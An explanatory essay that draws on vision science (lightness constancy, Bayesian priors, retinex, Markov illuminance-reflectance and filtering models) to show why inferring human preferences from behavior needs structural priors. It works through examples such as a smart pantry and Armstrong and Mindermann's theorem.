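# What Perceptual Science Teaches About the Priors Needed to Infer Human Preferences from Behavior

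## Why is inferring preferences from behavior like seeing?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists do it when they estimate demand from purchases, and companies do it when they rank a news feed by a user's past clicks. But different wants can produce the same behavior. A diner who orders salad may love it, or may be on a diet and wish it were steak.

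Seeing poses a problem of the same form. The light that enters the eye depends on both the surfaces in view and the light source, and many combinations of the two send the eye exactly the same light. People still judge most surfaces correctly because the visual system relies on assumptions about what the world is usually like. When one of these assumptions is false, the result is an illusion. Vision scientists have studied this problem for more than a century, and they can check people's judgments by measuring the surface, which researchers who study preferences can't do with a preference.

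### A gray patch

Take a single gray patch. Its *reflectance* is the share of light it reflects, a number between 0 and 1. The *illumination* is the light falling on it, and the *luminance* is the light that reaches the eye from it. Leaving units aside,

$$\text{luminance} = \text{reflectance} \times \text{illumination}.$$

Luminance is the product of a surface's reflectance and its illumination. A luminance of 30 could come from a darkish surface with reflectance 0.3 under an illumination of 100, a lighter surface with reflectance 0.6 under an illumination of 50, or infinitely many other combinations. *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* explains that the visual system has direct access only to the product, so nothing can recover the physically correct combination without further information.

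This is an *inverse problem*, which means working back from observed effects to their hidden causes. A *forward model* describes the opposite direction, from causes to what an observer would see or measure. Kersten (1997), in *Inverse 3-D graphics*, compared the forward direction to computer graphics. A graphics program encrypts the description of a scene as an image, and seeing decodes it. The forward direction is easier. Multiplying 0.3 by 100 always gives 30, but you can't recover 0.3 and 100 from 30 alone.

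Poggio and Torre (1984), in *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, called early vision "inverse optics" and argued that most of its problems are *ill-posed*. The idea goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1902 set out three conditions for a well-behaved problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes smoothly with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The gray patch fails the second because it has more than one solution. Poggio and Torre turned to regularization, a branch of mathematics for such problems. Roughly, it chooses among the possible solutions by adding a requirement that does not come from the image, for instance that the solution be smooth.

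### What a prior does

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, already thought of perception as "unconscious inference". Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, illustrate his point with cylinders. A strongly curved cylinder seen from a high angle can cast the same image on the retina as a flatter one seen from lower down, and Helmholtz proposed that built-in knowledge of scenes, and of how images form, resolves the ambiguity. Bayes' rule gives the proposal an exact form:

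$$p(\text{scene} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{scene}) \; p(\text{scene})}{p(\text{image})}$$

The *prior*, p(scene), is the probability the observer assigns to each scene before seeing the image. The *likelihood*, p(image | scene), is the probability of the image if that scene were the real one, which comes from the forward model. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each scene after seeing the image. The denominator is the same for every scene and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

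Suppose the patch's reflectance is either 0.3 or 0.6, equally often, and the illumination is independently either 50 or 100, with 50 three times as common. The four possible scenes have luminances of 15, 30, 30 and 60. A reading of 30 rules out two of them but can't distinguish the other two, because both would produce exactly that reading. Their likelihoods are equal, so the posterior odds are the same as the prior odds, three to one in favor of the lighter surface in the dimmer light.

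Priors in research models are less tidy. One assumption in Murray's (2020) *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions* is that reflectances mostly lie between 3% and 90%. A luminance of 30 is then consistent with any illumination from about 33 to 1,000, a thirtyfold range, so the model needs further assumptions about edges and shadows to narrow it.

Kersten and colleagues stress that the less reliable the features in the image are, the more the prior shapes what the observer sees. An observer who applies Bayes' rule flawlessly makes the best guess available, and so does best on average over all the images that come along. The observer will still be wrong about some images, because the best guess may be false when the scene is unusual. In that sense, even an ideal observer may "see" illusions.

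Kersten and colleagues also distinguish the parts of a scene that matter for a task from those that interfere with it. Someone judging a surface's shade doesn't need an exact estimate of the light, but still has to allow for it, because an error about the light causes an error about the surface.

### Cake or fruit

In inferring preferences, behavior plays the role that luminance plays in vision. The observer wants to recover the *reward function*, which represents numerically how much a person values each outcome or action. The *planner* is the process, including any biases, that turns those values into choices. Haste, forgetfulness, and weak will are part of the planner. Computer scientists call inferring a reward function from observed behavior *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behavior that earns a lot of reward.

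IRL needs a forward model of choice, and a standard one is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in value. For a choice between cake and fruit it comes down to

$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-b\,d)},$$

where *d* is the value of cake minus the value of fruit and *b* measures rationality. At *b* = 0 the person picks at random. A large positive *b* describes someone who nearly always takes the better option, and a negative *b* describes someone who tends to take the worse one.

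Suppose someone picks cake 90% of the time. Setting P to 0.9 gives exp(−*bd*) = 1/9, so *bd* = ln 9, or about 2.2. The choices determine only the product *bd*, not *b* or *d* separately. If *b* = 1 and *d* = 2.2, the person likes cake a good deal and chooses a bit carelessly. If *b* = 2.2 and *d* = 1, the person has a milder preference for cake and chooses more carefully. If *b* = −1 and *d* = −2.2, the person prefers fruit and regularly acts against that preference.

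Watching for another year, or even recording a million choices, would estimate the 90% more precisely but would not separate *b* from *d*. In technical terms, the product *bd* is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine its value, but *b* and *d* individually are not.

| | Judging a surface | Judging a preference |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer has | luminance | behavior |
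| What the observer wants | reflectance | reward function |
| What gets in the way | illumination | planner |
| Forward model | reflectance × illumination | noisy rationality, or a rival to it |
| What the data fix | 30 | *bd* ≈ 2.2 |

Value has no natural scale, so for one person facing one choice in constant conditions, *b* = 1 with *d* = 2.2 and *b* = 2.2 with *d* = 1 differ only in units. The difference matters once something changes. If the same person picks cake only 75% of the time late at night, *bd* falls to ln 3, about 1.1, exactly half of what it was. The person's appetite for cake may have halved, or the person may be tired and choosing half as carefully. Similarly, when a patch's luminance drops from 30 to 15, the surface may be darker or the light may be dimmer.

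Choosing units does not rule out a negative *b*, which reverses what the person wants. The observer of behavior is therefore worse off than the observer of the patch, who knows that reflectance and illumination are never negative and only has to infer how large they are.

The cake example can also violate Hadamard's other conditions. If the person takes cake on twenty occasions out of twenty, no finite *bd* gives a probability of exactly 1, so no solution matches the record. Near that limit, a small change in frequency changes *bd* a lot. Choosing cake 99% of the time gives a *bd* of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. A prior that makes very large values improbable fixes both problems. But if that prior is symmetric around zero, it still treats the cake lover and the self-defeating fruit lover as equally likely.

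Most people would rule out the fruit lover. That is a sensible assumption, but nothing in the record of choices supports it. An assumption like this, about the form of the causes or of the forward model, is called a *structural prior*. A mismatch between the assumed forward model and the real one is called *misspecification*.

### From things to persons

The comparison between seeing and reading people predates algorithms for inferring preferences. The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider wrote his 1920 doctoral dissertation in Graz, under the philosopher Alexius Meinong, on how people can learn about objects outside the mind from sensations within it. A popular theory, which owed much to Helmholtz, held that people infer objects as the causes of their sensations. Reisenzein and Rudolph retell Meinong's puzzle for this theory in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*. The sensation of a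 stone has a long chain of causes, so Meinong asked why a person sees the stone and not the sun that lights it or the rays that reach the eye.

Heider answered by dividing the environment into things and media. Things are coherent and fairly stable, and they shape what happens around them. Media such as light and air take their shape from things and have little effect on them in return. *Fritz Heider* (Malle and Ickes, 2000) gives his example of a ticking watch, which makes the air vibrate in a pattern that then reaches the eardrum. Perception has to reconstruct the thing from its effects on the medium, and Heider called this reconstruction *attribution*. People say they see a house rather than sunlight. In terms of priors, Heider was proposing a structural one, in which the perceiver looks for a stable cause and discounts the medium that carried its effects.

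Social psychologists later made "attribution" famous as a word for explaining behavior, and Heider himself extended it to that use. According to Reisenzein and Rudolph, he treated perceiving persons as a special but much harder case of perceiving things. Persons are active and complicated, and the causes to be inferred are their beliefs, desires and sentiments. Reconstructing these takes considerable background knowledge about how people work.

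The best-known product of this step is the short film that Heider and Simmel (1944) showed to students in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 of the students only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, and many wrote a connected story of a fight, a chase and an escape. Heider and Simmel explicitly compared this to vision. A viewer attributes a color partly to the object and partly to the illumination, and in the same way attributes a movement to one figure or another.

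Their analysis also shows that the same motion can fit different intentions. When two figures move in file, the rear one may be chasing or the front one may be leading. In the original film, almost everyone saw the large triangle chase the other two, having just watched it win a fight. Another group saw the film in reverse, with the small figures now behind the large one. Of the nine viewers in that group who gave a definite account of the scene, four saw the small figures chasing and five saw the large triangle leading. Their interpretations matched the character they had given the large triangle. Those who saw it being chased called it timid, cowardly, cautious or guilty of something, while those who saw it leading mostly called it a bully or a person of initiative.

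Heider and Simmel compare motives to the solid objects in a landscape seen from a train. The view through the window changes constantly, and we can make sense of it only as a view of objects laid out in space. In the same way, we can make sense of a series of actions only in terms of what somebody wants.

None of this shows that the viewers were right. Heider and Simmel explicitly set the question of correctness aside, and the cardboard triangles had no motives for viewers to identify. Malle and Ickes also caution that Heider planned the film with a pair of lovers and an intruding bully in mind, so the viewers' agreement may show that they understood his story rather than that people project minds onto any moving shape.

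Heider also thought that perceivers favor simple structure in both shapes and people. *Balance Theory, Unit Relations, and Attribution* (Crandall, Silvia and colleagues, 2007) quotes his example of a cross, which people see as two straight lines rather than two corners that happen to meet. Similarly, people want to see others as consistent, so when a friend is rude, they prefer to infer that the friend did not mean it. However, a theorem shows that a simplicity prior alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

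Long before the film, Heider had refined the ideas of his dissertation into a *lens model* of perception, published in 1930, which inspired the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a property of the world produces many cues, none fully dependable, and the perceiver combines them into one judgment, much as a lens focuses rays. *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) applied one research design to both social perception and size constancy, which is seeing an object as the same size although its distance changes. Brunswik graded a cue by how well it predicts the property in the perceiver's surroundings. A banana's color, unlike its sticker, is a good cue to its ripeness. By this measure, a cue's value depends on the setting. A smile may predict liking well among friends but hardly at all across a shop counter, so an observer who learned about smiles among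 friends will misread the shop assistant.

### Sonar and the smart pantry

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) restate the difficulty for algorithms that work from records of human behavior. They call a problem an *inversion problem* when its goal involves a mental state that the behavioral data do not directly measure, and they compare it to sonar. A submarine commander in dark water cannot see the surroundings and has only the times that sound waves take to come back. The commander can use physics to convert those times into distances, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity.

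If sound travels at 1,500 meters per second, an echo that returns after two seconds puts the object 1,500 meters away. If the water is colder than the commander thinks and the true speed is 1,450 meters per second, the object is 50 meters closer, and repeating the ping will repeat the error. A list of echo times is obviously not a picture of the object. Kleinberg et al. argue that a list of clicks is about as far from a list of preferences, though it looks like something one can read directly.

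The main example is an imaginary kitchen appliance, a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders food accordingly. The manufacturer has good motives and wants owners to enjoy the pantry over the long term, so that they buy another or tell their friends. In many ways the product works. It reliably orders milk, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner cannot resist Doritos when they are in the house, and as a compromise keeps a few small bags and no large ones. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than he or she wants to, and would not pay much to keep the appliance.

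In terms of the cake formula, the pantry in effect assumes that *b* is positive everywhere, so the owner must value whatever they eat often. This assumption is accurate enough for milk and makes the inference much easier, but for Doritos it mistakes a weakness for a preference. The small bags were also evidence. An observer who allows for weak will would see them as a deliberate limit, while one who doesn't would see an inefficient way to buy a lot of chips.

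Kleinberg et al. emphasize that more data alone does not solve the problem. A longer record would improve the pantry's forecast of what its owner will eat, but that forecast was already quite good. The same holds for software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' past reports. It learns what radiologists write, which is not always what they would conclude at their best. Kleinberg et al. cite evidence that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and they know of no such system that takes fatigue into account. Fatigue plays the role here that dim light plays in seeing, and nobody has recorded how tired the radiologists were.

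Whether the pantry is right depends on what "preferences" means. Kleinberg et al. use the word for what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition is open to dispute. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, study behavior itself, and one could argue that the wish to eat the Doritos is as much a true preference as the wish to ration them. Vision scientists have no similar dispute about the reflectance of a piece of gray card.

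A pantry that assumed nothing about its owner could not even order milk, so some assumptions have to come from outside the data. We need to determine which assumptions are worth making and what errors each one causes. A *preference illusion* is a confident but false estimate of a preference, caused by an assumption that usually helps. The owner's supposed love of large bags of Doritos is an example.

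## How does the eye tell a dark surface from a dim light?

A white page still looks white when its reader carries it from a sunny window into a dim hallway, although it reflects far less light there. Vision scientists use the term *lightness constancy* for this tendency to see a surface as the same shade of gray when the light on it changes. *Lightness* is how reflective a surface looks, and *brightness* is how much light seems to come from it. People judge lightness well, though far from perfectly, and theories of how they do it differ in their assumptions about surfaces and lights.

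### Two pictures in one

The gray patch had one luminance and two unknowns. Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, write the same problem for a whole image:

$$I(x,y) = r(x,y)\,s(x,y)$$

At each position (*x*, *y*), *I* is the luminance, *r* is the reflectance and *s* is the shading, meaning the illumination that reaches that point. For matte surfaces under one distant lamp, the shading has a formula of its own:

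$$s(x,y) = \lambda\, N(x,y)\cdot L$$

Here λ is the strength of the lamp, *N* is the direction the surface faces and *L* is the direction of the lamp. The dot product of *N* and *L* is the cosine of the angle between them. A surface that faces the lamp gets the full light, and one tilted 60 degrees away gets half. Bending a sheet of metal can therefore darken part of it, just as paint can.

An image with a thousand points provides a thousand luminances, but the eye must infer two thousand numbers, a reflectance and an illumination for each point. Color adds more unknowns. In *Bayesian color constancy*, Brainard and Freeman (1997) consider ten surfaces under one light, viewed through three kinds of sensor, which gives 30 measurements. If 31 numbers describe each surface and another 31 describe the light, there are 341 unknowns. Adelson and Pentland conclude that any mechanism for separating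 reflectance from illumination must make assumptions about regularities in the natural world.

### Sharp edges and slow gradients

Edwin Land and John McCann's *retinex* theory (1971) relies on the fact that reflectance usually changes abruptly across a scene, while lighting usually changes gradually. It therefore attributes sharp changes in luminance to reflectance and ignores gradual ones.

Suppose a card with reflectance 0.8 lies to the left of a card with reflectance 0.4, and the illumination falls smoothly from 100 at the far left to 50 at the far right. The luminance falls gradually from 80 to 60 at the border, where the illumination is 75. It then drops abruptly to 30 and falls gradually to 20. Comparing the two ends gives the wrong reflectance ratio, four to one. Keeping only the abrupt drop from 60 to 30 gives the true ratio, two to one.

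Retinex assumes that sharp edges are changes of paint, which works well for the flat collages of gray paper, called Mondrians, used in most lightness experiments. Adelson and Pentland drew two figures for which the assumption fails. Each is a three-by-three array of gray parallelograms, and each gray has the same neighbors in both figures. The parallelograms lean horizontally in one figure and vertically in the other, and people see each as a sheet folded into a zigzag, with the folds running in different directions. An edge that looks like a change of paint in one figure looks like a fold in the other. When people adjusted the middle patch until its reflectance seemed to match the patches above and below it, their settings for the two figures were very different. Retinex can't produce that difference. All the edges are sharp, so it attributes them all to paint and describes both figures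 as flat sheets covered in gray polygons.

### Which gray is white?

Even on a flat collage, luminance ratios don't determine reflectances, because a ratio of two to one fits reflectances of 0.8 and 0.4 as well as 0.4 and 0.2. Land and McCann solved this by treating the brightest patch as white. In 1999 Alan Gilchrist and colleagues made a version of this rule part of their *anchoring theory*, which Murray summarizes. Within each region that seems to share one light, the highest luminance gets a reflectance of 0.90 and everything else scales with it, so luminances of 60, 30 and 6 become reflectances of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.09. Under this rule alone, a medium gray would be mistaken for white if its region contained nothing lighter. Anchoring theory moderates the rule by letting a patch's lightness depend on the wider scene as well as on its own region. However, Murray points out that anyone applying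 the theory still has to decide where the lighting boundaries are and how strong they are, which is a large part of the original problem.

Brainard and Freeman showed that the brightest-is-white rule follows from Bayes' rule for a certain class of priors. As a simple case, suppose all reflectances between 0 and 1 are equally probable. A matte surface can't reflect more light than it receives, so if the highest luminance in view is 60, the illumination is at least 60. Under an illumination of 60, luminances spread evenly from 0 to 60. Under an illumination of 120, they spread evenly from 0 to 120, which makes any particular luminance half as probable and any particular set of eight luminances 1/2⁸, or 1/256, as probable. Unless bright lights are far more common than dim ones, the best explanation is the dimmest light that could produce the observed luminances, and under that light the brightest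 surface is white.

### The best guess depends on the cost of being wrong

Bayes' rule gives a probability for every possible scene, but an observer usually has to settle on one. A *loss function* specifies how bad each possible error would be, and the best guess is the one with the lowest expected loss. Brainard and Freeman use a tiny version of the problem to show how much the choice of loss function can matter. Two unknown numbers, *a* and *b*, each lie between 0 and 4, with all values equally likely. A slightly noisy measurement of their product gives 1. The posterior then forms a curved ridge of constant height over all the pairs whose product is 1.

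If every error is equally bad, however small, the best guess is the highest point of the posterior. Here no single point is highest, because all points along the ridge are equally high. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best guess is the average of the posterior, which is *a* = *b* = 1.3. That answer is odd, because 1.3 times 1.3 is about 1.7 and the measurement was 1.

Brainard and Freeman argue that neither loss suits perception. Someone can misjudge a ball's speed slightly and still catch it, but once the error is large enough to miss the ball, a larger error makes no difference. Their "local mass" loss therefore treats small errors as almost correct and all large errors as about equally bad. With this loss, the best guess is *a* = *b* = 1.0, where the ridge is widest. Near that point, changing *a* by 0.1 changes the product by only 0.1, so many neighboring pairs also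 fit the measurement. Near *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 4, the same change in *a* moves the product by 0.4, so few neighboring pairs fit. If the observer cares much more about one number than the other, the best guess moves to 0.37 and 2.7.

The measurement, prior and posterior are the same in all these cases. The cake example had the same form, since the choices fixed only the product of carefulness and liking, so a single best estimate of how much someone likes cake would depend partly on how the observer meant to use it. The effect isn't always large, though. Brainard and Freeman found only moderate sensitivity to the shape of the loss function in their simulations of color.

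Those simulations used a prior for surfaces based on measurements of standard colored papers and a prior for lights based on a model of daylight. Each scene had eight random surfaces under one light. The local-mass method estimated the light better than five other algorithms, including a "gray world" algorithm, which assumes that average surface reflectance is the same in every scene. Brainard and Freeman then drew the surfaces from a bluer or yellower population without changing the priors. The local-mass estimates got worse, but more slowly than the gray-world estimates, because the gray-world algorithm attributes any shift in the average to a change of light.

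They also note that constancy doesn't require correct estimates. An observer who judged every surface a fifth too dark, whatever the light, would have perfect constancy even though every estimate was wrong.

### The workshop

Retinex relies on one assumption and has no fallback when that assumption fails. Adelson and Pentland explain the alternative with a story about a workshop that builds stage sets. A customer brings in a picture of one of the folded figures and wants a real scene that looks exactly like it. The workshop employs a painter, a lighting designer and a sheet-metal worker, and each can do the job almost alone.

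The painter charges $5 for a rectangle and $5 per side for any other polygon. The metalworker charges $2 for each right-angled cut or bend and $5 for each odd-angled one. A floodlight costs $5 and a custom spotlight $30. A supervisor who can coordinate the others charges $30 for the job.

| Whose plan | What they build | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Painter | a flat sheet with nine painted polygons, under a floodlight | 180 + 8 + 5 = $193 |
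| Lighting designer | a plain white sheet with nine shaped spotlights on it | 270 + 8 = $278 |
| Metalworker | oddly bent pieces that line up from only one viewpoint, under a floodlight | 120 + 30 + 5 = $155 |
| Supervisor | a square sheet painted in three strips and folded twice, under a floodlight | 8 + 15 + 4 + 5 + 30 = $62 |

Adelson and Pentland give the supervisor's bill as $47, but by their own fee list it should be $62. They charge $5 in total for three painted rectangles that should cost $5 each, and they leave out the floodlight. The corrected bill is still by far the lowest. The supervisor's folded sheet is also what people immediately see in the picture.

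The painter can reproduce any image, and a slide projector can do the same with light. No image can rule out these explanations, so the workshop has to rule them out by price. Making paint expensive everywhere wouldn't work, because some surfaces really are painted. The prices also have to be right relative to one another. If the painter charged $1 per side instead of $5, the flat painting would cost $49, and the workshop would conclude that the customer's picture showed a flat painted sheet.

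The theory that people want exactly what they do fits every act, just as paint on a flat surface can account for any image. An observer who wants to avoid this theory therefore has to assign it a low prior probability.

The prices in this story act as priors. If the price of a scene is minus the logarithm of its probability, then adding prices is the same as multiplying probabilities, and the cheapest scene is the most probable one. Adelson and Pentland admit that they chose their prices to make the story work. They suggest that a serious system could get its prices from experiments on what people see, or from how often real objects produce particular images. The first method would reproduce people's illusions too, while the second would be meant to recover what is actually there.

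A price list also provides no way to find proposals, and the supervisor never explains how he found his. Adelson and Pentland wrote a program that finds a proposal for simple folded figures. It moves each corner toward or away from the viewer, without changing its place in the image, until the angles are as close to right angles as possible. Then it moves the lamp so that shading explains as many edges as possible, and it attributes the rest to paint. For a zigzag figure, the program arrived at square panels, right-angled folds and only two shades of paint.

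It also found a second solution at the same cost, with the folds reversed in depth and the lamp moved from above to below. People who look at the figure for a while see it flip between the same two shapes. The paint is the same in both solutions, so an observer who only wants the reflectances doesn't need to decide which way the sheet folds.

### Seven soft assumptions

Murray's model carries the idea of a price list over to gray images in general, provided they are small. He calls it MIR, for "Markov illuminance and reflectance". It takes an image of 16 by 16 squares and looks for a map of reflectance and a map of illumination that multiply to give the image. The probability of a pair of maps *X* is

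$$P(X) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \varepsilon_i(C_i)\Big),$$

where each *Cᵢ* is a patch of two by two squares, *εᵢ* is the cost of what the maps contain there, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. A pair of maps that costs 3 units more than another is about 20 times less probable. The costs express seven assumptions:

- Reflectance mostly lies between 3% and 90%.
- Dim light is more probable than bright light.
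- Edges in the illumination are rarer than edges in reflectance.
- Both kinds of edge usually occur where the luminance changes.
- An X-junction, where two edges cross, is evidence of an edge in the illumination.
- Costs apply to uniform regions of the image, so a large plain area doesn't count many times over.
- Edges in the illumination tend to be straighter than edges in reflectance.

All of these are soft: the model can violate any of them, but each violation adds a penalty. The model searches for a pair of maps with a low total penalty using *belief propagation*, which passes information between overlapping patches about the values that suit each one best. After many rounds, a boundary on one side of the image can change the interpretation of a square on the other side. The method isn't guaranteed to find the maps with the lowest penalty, or even to converge, but it usually works well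 in practice.

Several facts about lightness that anchoring theory states as separate rules follow from these penalties. The model favors the dimmest light that keeps reflectances at or below 90%, so the brightest patch in each lighting region comes out nearly white. If a small patch is far brighter than everything around it, the penalty for adding a lighting region is too large, and the model gives the patch a reflectance above 100%, which is how Murray represents a glowing surface. If the same patch is larger, adding a brighter light carries the smaller penalty, and the patch comes out as an ordinary white surface. People are also less likely to see large areas as glowing.

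MIR explains *simultaneous contrast* in the same way. In this illusion, a gray square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one. MIR attributes the border between the two backgrounds partly to a change of paint and partly to a change of light. The square on the black side therefore seems to be in dimmer light, and a surface that sends the same luminance to the eye in dimmer light must be more reflective. Helmholtz gave much the same explanation.

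Murray tested the model against the judgments of 20 people who looked at figures printed on paper under even lighting. They said which of two marked areas had the lighter ink, although the ink was the same in both. They also compared pairs of figures and said in which one the two areas seemed to differ more. In his first version of the argyle figure, however, a pattern that seems to have strips of bright and dim light across it, observers saw a strong illusion but disagreed about which area looked lighter. Murray compares this to the 2015 photograph of a dress whose colors people disagreed about. He redrew the figure with clearer lighting boundaries, and 17 observers, 11 of them from the first group, then saw the illusion in the expected direction.

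He ran MIR and three rival models on the same images and counted how often each got the direction of people's judgments right:

| Model | Single figures (of 11) | Pairs of figures (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| MIR | 8 | 7 |
| ODOG, a filtering model | 11 | 2 |
| High-pass filter | 9 | 2 |
| Retinex, in a 1999 version | 9 | 3 |

The pairs are the harder test because most match an illusion with a similar-looking control figure that produces little or no illusion. A model that predicts an equally strong illusion in the control hasn't explained the illusion. All three rival models make this mistake with the argyle figure.

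MIR's worst failure is *White's effect*. Gray bars that interrupt the black stripes of a grating look lighter than identical gray bars that interrupt the white stripes, even though the long sides of the lighter-looking bars touch white. A model that infers bright light from bright surroundings should predict that those bars look darker.

Kobayashi and Kitaoka (2022), in *Simple Assumptions to Improve Markov Illuminance and Reflectance*, repaired this failure with three changes. They let information pass along every link between neighboring squares, where Murray's version used only some. They made lighting changes more probable in the model when an image has more contrast. They also refined the rule about X-junctions, so that the model counts one as evidence of a lighting boundary only if luminance changes in the same direction on both tiles the boundary crosses. A shadow that falls across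 a light and a dark tile darkens both. At the corners of a checkerboard, luminance drops across one row and rises across the next, which no single shadow can cause.

The original model gave both sets of bars in White's effect a reflectance of 0.41. The repaired one gives 0.46 and 0.41, a difference in the same direction as people's judgments. Slight random noise in the image almost abolishes simultaneous contrast in the original model, but the repaired model still predicts it. However, Kobayashi and Kitaoka designed their changes by repeatedly testing them on illusions of this kind, and for some figures they relied on their own informal impressions of what people see. The repaired model still fails on several variants of White's effect, and it does worse than the original on one version of the "snake" illusion.

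### Can filters do the job without a lamp?

Another tradition, which goes back to Ernst Mach and Ewald Hering, explains simultaneous contrast without assuming that the visual system makes any inference about light. Nerve cells early in the visual system respond to differences between a spot and its surroundings, so a gray square on black gives a stronger response than the same square on white. A modern version, ODOG ("oriented difference of Gaussians"), has no representation of light sources, shadows or surfaces. It passes an image through 42 filters, in seven sizes and six orientations, and then evens out the total response across orientations.

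Blakeslee and McCourt (2015), in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*, defend this approach and argue that much of the disagreement is about words. When a shadow has a visible edge, people can separately judge how much light an area seems to send (its brightness), how it contrasts with its neighbors, and how reflective it is. Judging reflectance then requires inferring the lighting. When no lighting boundary is visible, people have no basis for that inference, and their judgments of reflectance are identical to their judgments of brightness or contrast. On this view, people do make such inferences, but many famous illusions don't involve them.

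Comparisons of models have given mixed results. *Empirical evaluation of computational models of lightness perception* (Nedimović, Zdravković and Domijan, 2022) compared the output of eight models on 13 displays with the judgments of 85 people online. FLODOG, a descendant of ODOG, got the direction of the effect right for seven of nine kinds of display, while MIR did so for only two. But none of the nine was an argyle, a snake or another of the shadow-like figures on which MIR had outperformed other models. MIR was also the only model to match people's setting for a gray patch in a simple collage. Every model missed on a more complex collage, which is a serious failure because that display was the closest to an ordinary scene.

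In *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences*, Kobayashi and Shapiro (2025) question whether counting the illusions a model handles is a fair test of it. If five illusions share one cause, a model that handles that cause gets credit five times. They measured how strongly each person saw each illusion and looked for illusions whose strengths varied together across people. In their first experiment, with 219 people, the 26 illusions fell roughly into three groups: contrast, White's effect, and *assimilation*, in which an area looks more like its surroundings. People who saw strong contrast effects did not tend to see weak assimilation, so the two are probably separate processes rather than opposite ends of one.

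FLODOG predicted the direction of 24 of these 26 illusions, which came from the set its developers used to test it. It predicted the direction of nine of the 14 illusions in a second set, which included some new designs. The sizes of its predicted illusions did not correlate significantly with the sizes people reported in either set. Kobayashi and Shapiro couldn't test MIR because it accepts only 16-by-16 images.

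A filtering model can therefore get many surfaces right without representing the light, just as the smart pantry got the milk right without modeling its owner's weaknesses. Filtering models have the most trouble where an illusion depends on an apparent lighting boundary. Murray suggests that the two approaches may be compatible, with MIR describing the problem that vision solves and filters describing how nerve cells solve it.

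### Networks that see better than people

Researchers have recently trained neural networks on computer-generated scenes in which the true reflectance of every point is known. In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave such a network and a group of people the same task. A reference patch lay in the shade of a large sphere, and a second patch under a lamp. The observer adjusted the second patch until the two seemed to have the same reflectance.

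They scored the results with the *Thouless ratio*, which is 1 for someone who matches reflectance exactly and 0 for someone who only matches luminance. Suppose the reference patch has a reflectance of 0.4 and the lamp gives the second patch four times as much light. Someone who matches reflectance sets the second patch to 0.4, and someone who matches luminance sets it to 0.1. A setting of 0.2 scores 0.5, because the ratio uses logarithms and 0.2 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.4 on a log scale.

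The network averaged 0.79, while the seven people in the analysis averaged 0.32 or 0.38 (the article gives both figures), probably in part because the scenes were simple, matte and shown on a flat screen. The network and the people also used different evidence. When Flachot and colleagues made the immediate surroundings of the two patches equally luminous, people's average fell to 0.09 but the network's hardly changed. When they removed the shadows from the floor, the network did much worse but people did about as well as before. Several people said afterward that they hadn't noticed that shadows were sometimes missing.

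This difference does not necessarily hold for all networks. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (2026) describes a color constancy network whose performance drops much as people's does when information from an object's immediate surroundings is removed. Models that rely mainly on averages over the whole image do not show this pattern, even when their overall constancy is comparable.

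Flachot and colleagues also trained their network on images made by ray tracing, a popular way of generating realistic scenes. Ray tracing leaves more grain in dimly lit areas. The network scored 0.97 on these images, close to perfect, but it had learned to use the grain to judge the lighting. The evidence came from a condition with no legitimate clue to the lighting, where an observer should score zero. People did, but the network averaged 0.07, a small but statistically reliable excess that only the grain could explain. Flachot and colleagues recommend that other researchers include a condition like this whenever they test a network on computer-generated scenes.

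## Why is simplicity not enough to separate wants from mistakes?

In the workshop, prices ruled out the all-paint explanation, but simplicity alone can't be relied on to rule out the theory that people want exactly what they do. Occam's razor favors the simplest explanation that fits the facts, so an observer who relied on it would need no opinion about what people are likely to want. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are about as short as any explanation can be. They also argued, less conclusively, that the sensible explanation is longer.

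### Any want fits any behavior

A *policy* lists what a person would do in every possible situation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, a planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and turns it into a policy π:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

In this setup, the observer knows the person's whole policy, π, in advance and can already predict everything the person will do, so more watching adds nothing. All that remains is to split π into a planner and a reward function. A pair is called *compatible* with π if it reproduces π.

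In a simple case, the owner of the smart pantry makes just two choices. In the shop, the owner buys a small bag of chips rather than a large one. On the sofa, with an open bag in reach, the owner keeps eating rather than stopping. The policy is "less in the shop, more on the sofa". Most people would say that the owner wants to eat less, acts on that wish in the shop and gives in on the sofa.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy, which proves the theorem. Whether the person wants fewer chips, more chips or a world without chips, this planner would still output the policy of buying the small bag and finishing it.

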